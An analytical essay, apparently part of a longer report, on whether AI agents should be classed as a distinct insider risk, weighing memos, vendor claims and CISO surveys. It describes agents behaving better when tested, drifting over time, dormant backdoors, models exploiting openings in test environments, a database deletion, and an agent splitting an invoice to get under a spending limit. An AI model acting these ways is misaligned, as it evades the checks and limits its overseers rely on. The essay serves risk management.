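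The wording does leave a gap, but an agency could close it by changing "a person" to "a person or AI system", which would add agents to the existing class without creating a new one. Even without this change, the agency still has some protection because its access controls and logs apply to software. The suggestion that models may be the greater risk is less well supported, because it also depends on how often they misbehave at work, and the memo's evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests.

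They also claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable about harm, since a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaks it, but wrong about prevention. An agency can't deter a model with prison, and it can't run a job applicant through 30,000 trial tasks as it could a model. If the claim were true in every respect, it would undermine the case for a distinct class, since agencies could put models through their existing programme for staff.

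The memo's recommendations are closer to a middle position. They adapt measures such as security clearance and continuous vetting to AI. Agencies would test models adversarially in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions, and keep adding controls for models that get past both the tests and the monitoring. They would also define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain the model, revoke its access and review the case.

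Disqualification is one human procedure that would need to change before it could apply to AI. An agency that suspends an analyst's clearance loses one analyst, but if it disqualifies a model, it may have to switch off every agent that runs on that model, including thousands that have caused no trouble. It would need a replacement model ready and a rule for deciding when one agent's behaviour counts against the rest.

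### A definition limited to misaligned agents

Chu uses the term "agentic insider threat" much more narrowly, only for agents that act against human intentions because training gave them a subtly wrong goal, with no outside adversary involved. This excludes agents that follow instructions in a criminal's email or misread a date. If companies restricted "insider threat" in the same way for staff, they would exclude careless and deceived employees, who account for about three-quarters of incidents in the Ponemon study.

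The narrow definition isolates the kind of case that existing categories fit worst, because there is no thief, no supplier breach and no faulty line of code. But Chu's two subtypes don't both match it. One is drift, a gradual change in behaviour as an agent with long-term memory accumulates experience. The other is a dormant backdoor, harmful behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only after a particular trigger. Someone normally has to plant a backdoor, so that subtype usually involves an adversary.

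Chu also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because such an agent by definition behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only later. This is true, but only because the definition excludes any misaligned agent that a test exposes. A deployer therefore cannot use the claim to estimate what share of misaligned agents its tests would catch. Tests can catch some bad behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute's did with Claude Mythos 5.

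The weaker claim that tests before deployment will miss some misaligned agents is well supported. Some harmful behaviour is too rare to appear in a short test, some agents may behave better when they detect a test, and drift begins only after deployment. Chu cites a simulation in which agents' behaviour changed significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, and treats that number as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 12 payments a day, the purchasing agent would reach 1,000 interactions in about 83 days if each payment counted as one. A test in the first week couldn't find that change, but a monthly test of the agent with its accumulated memory might.

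Chu concludes that companies should shift their effort from testing before deployment to continuous monitoring, and cites research in which fewer than 20 percent of enterprise deployments monitored agents' behaviour across sessions. More monitoring makes sense even without the absolute claim, but it can't replace testing because some harm happens within seconds.

### Whether agents only inherit risk from people

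The October 2026 TechRadar article by the chief marketing officer of Mimecast, a security vendor, argues against treating agents as a new category of insider risk. An agent runs on an employee's access or on a service account that an employee created, and its limits are whatever that employee thought to set. The same agent can therefore pose different levels of risk when different people use it. By this account, agents bring the same insider risk that companies have always had, but careless decisions lead to harm sooner.

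Much of the evidence supports this. The PocketOS agent could delete a database only because someone had left a powerful token within its reach. The article also points out that in the summer's incidents at Anthropic and Meta, the models used openings that people had left in the test environments. It suggests that most companies should worry more about access they have left unsecured than about agents that break out of containment.

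But while access limits how much damage an agent can do, the agent's behaviour affects how likely that damage is. If one employee used two agents with identical access, one running on the most resistant model in Gray Swan's test and the other on the least resistant, an attacker would be about 40 times as likely to succeed against the second. Access also doesn't explain why one agent uses a security gap and another stops to report it.

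TechRadar also concedes that existing tools don't apply to agents as well as existing principles do. Data loss prevention software, for instance, is designed for people moving files at human speed. The article makes a good case against a separate budget and committee for agents, but it gives no reason to handle them exactly like staff.

### Whether existing security frameworks are enough

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies raise a more practical objection. They advise organisations to manage AI security within their established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Agents run on ordinary computers and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. A separate class could lead to a second team with its own risk register, and each team might assume the other had checked the purchasing agent's token.

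The same guidance acknowledges that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents, and says an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat. This is compatible with the agencies' advice, which rules out a separate discipline for agents but not a separate category in an insider-risk programme. A company can keep careless and malicious employees in one programme while treating them quite differently, and it could add agents as a third group.

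### Motives and blame

To many people, "insider" suggests a spy or a resentful employee, so calling an agent an insider can imply motives it may not have. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* observes that dangers that depend on scheming may never materialise if an agent has no motivation. An investigator looking for a motive may also overlook a badly configured token.

The word "insider" could also shift blame. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI". This drew attention away from Railway's delete command, which took effect immediately. A deployer could likewise blame an insider's betrayal for a loss caused by its own decision to let an agent edit bank details. Chu describes a chain of responsibility that runs from the developer through the deployer, the user and the agent to the agent's tools, with no link obviously responsible.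 Attackers can exploit this by designing attacks that are hard to attribute.

The established definitions cover people who mean no harm, so the lack of a harmful motive doesn't rule agents out. NPSA also distinguishes insider risk from insider threat, which lets a company say that an agent carries insider risk without claiming that it intends anything.

Blame is a more serious concern. An employer can dismiss or sue an employee, but an agent has no money and can't answer to a court. The classification should therefore come with a rule that every agent has a named human owner and that no incident report lists the agent as the responsible party. The agencies similarly advise organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Air Canada couldn't escape liability by blaming its chatbot, and classifying the chatbot as an insider would hardly have changed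 that.

### Who promotes the label

Many of the companies that call agents insiders sell products for controlling them. Darktrace's press release *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026) launches a product for monitoring agents and quotes a company vice-president as saying that agents introduce "a new class of insider risk". In Fortune (2026), an executive at the security company Thales says insider risk is "no longer just about people". The chief executive of Gurucul, which sells insider-risk software, calls AI "an insider with delegated authority" in Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact*.

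These interests are a good reason to distrust the vendors' figures, but they don't refute the argument, which people who don't sell such products also support. Commercial interest can also favour the opposite view, since a vendor with an established insider-risk product gains if customers regard agents as ordinary insiders. Mimecast, whose executive argues against a new category, is also a security vendor.

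Nobody seems to have compared losses at companies that treat agents as a separate class of insider risk with losses at similar companies that don't. This missing evidence is a bigger problem for the argument than the vendors' motives. Until someone makes the comparison, the benefit of a separate class is a plausible inference from how agents differ from people.

### What security chiefs report

Help Net Security reports that 78 percent of the 600 CISOs in Trellix's survey, which has the newest figures on how companies classify agents, include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. DTEX reports that only 19 percent of organisations in the Ponemon study classified agents as equivalent to human insiders.

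Ponemon's interviews ended in September 2025, and Trellix's survey took place in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة*. The 59-point gap between their figures doesn't show that opinion changed that much in a year, because a company can include agents in its definition without considering them equivalent to people. "Machine identities" also covers accounts for ordinary scripts, which have existed for decades. Neither figure shows how many companies think agents need a distinct class.

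Trellix also asked companies that had experienced an insider incident what had caused their incidents. Asharq Al-Awsat and Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) give separate results for two countries, each with 40 respondents in the survey:

| Companies with an incident | Carelessness or accident | Deliberate abuse by people | AI or autonomous systems |
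|---|---|---|---|
| All 587 | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| United Arab Emirates | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Saudi Arabia | 47% | 31% | 20% |

The overall figures appear to be averages of each company's percentages, which can differ greatly from AI's share of all incidents. If one company had two incidents, one of them caused by AI, and another had 98, two of them caused by AI, the average of their shares would be 26 percent, but AI would have caused only 3 percent of the 100 incidents. The nine-point difference between the two countries could easily be due to chance, given so few respondents.

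The categories also overlap. If an employee carelessly gives an agent too much access and the agent deletes a database, a CISO could reasonably blame the employee or the agent. Many CISOs may not have the records to decide, since 63 percent said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. The survey has no separate category for stolen credentials, so comparing its percentages with Ponemon's can't show whether agents have displaced human causes.

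Help Net Security adds that 95 percent of the 600 companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to at least one insider incident in the past year. That is 97 percent of the companies that had any incident. The share is surprisingly high given that only 40 percent of large organisations in McKinsey's survey were scaling agents, which suggests that respondents interpreted "linked" or "autonomous system" broadly. The survey is fair evidence that CISOs now associate agents with insider risk, but it can't establish that agents cause 28 percent of the harm, because the attributions are the CISOs' own judgements. The costs that Khaleej Times reports, an average of $2.88 million a year for companies in the United Arab Emirates, also combine insider incidents of every cause.

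### What each classification would change

The manufacturer needs short-lived tokens, spending limits and a sandbox for its purchasing agent however it classifies the risk. The classification mainly affects who takes charge, what they check and what they record. The split invoice for $9,200 shows the differences:

| Classification | Response to the split invoice | What the company may miss |
|---|---|---|
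| Software risk | IT applies the $5,000 limit to whole invoices | Other ways in which the agent might get around a rule |
| Insider risk, with the same rules as staff | The insider-risk team reviews the agent's past payments and its access | The same behaviour in other agents that share its model |
| A separate group within the insider-risk programme | The team also tests every agent on that model with dummy invoices, and repeats the tests after updates | Little in principle, but the tests cost time and money |
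| A wholly separate class | A new AI-risk team runs the tests under its own rules | An employee who told the agent to split the invoice |
| Chu's narrow class | The company first has to establish whether a wrong goal from training caused the split | Errors and planted instructions, which other teams would handle |

A company with many agents would do best to treat them as a separate group within its existing insider-risk programme. It could then handle cases that involve both staff and agents in one place, and add only the procedures that agents need and staff don't, such as tests after each update and a list of which agents share a model. The manufacturer has few agents, so it could do the same by adding one page to its insider-risk policy.

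Incident records would also change. Under the first two classifications, the manufacturer might file the split invoice as a configuration error or a breach of purchasing policy, and later counts of failures involving agents would omit it. With a separate entry, the record would include the agent's model, instructions, permissions and human owner. If many companies kept such records, researchers could compare how often different agents cause losses without asking CISOs for their impressions.
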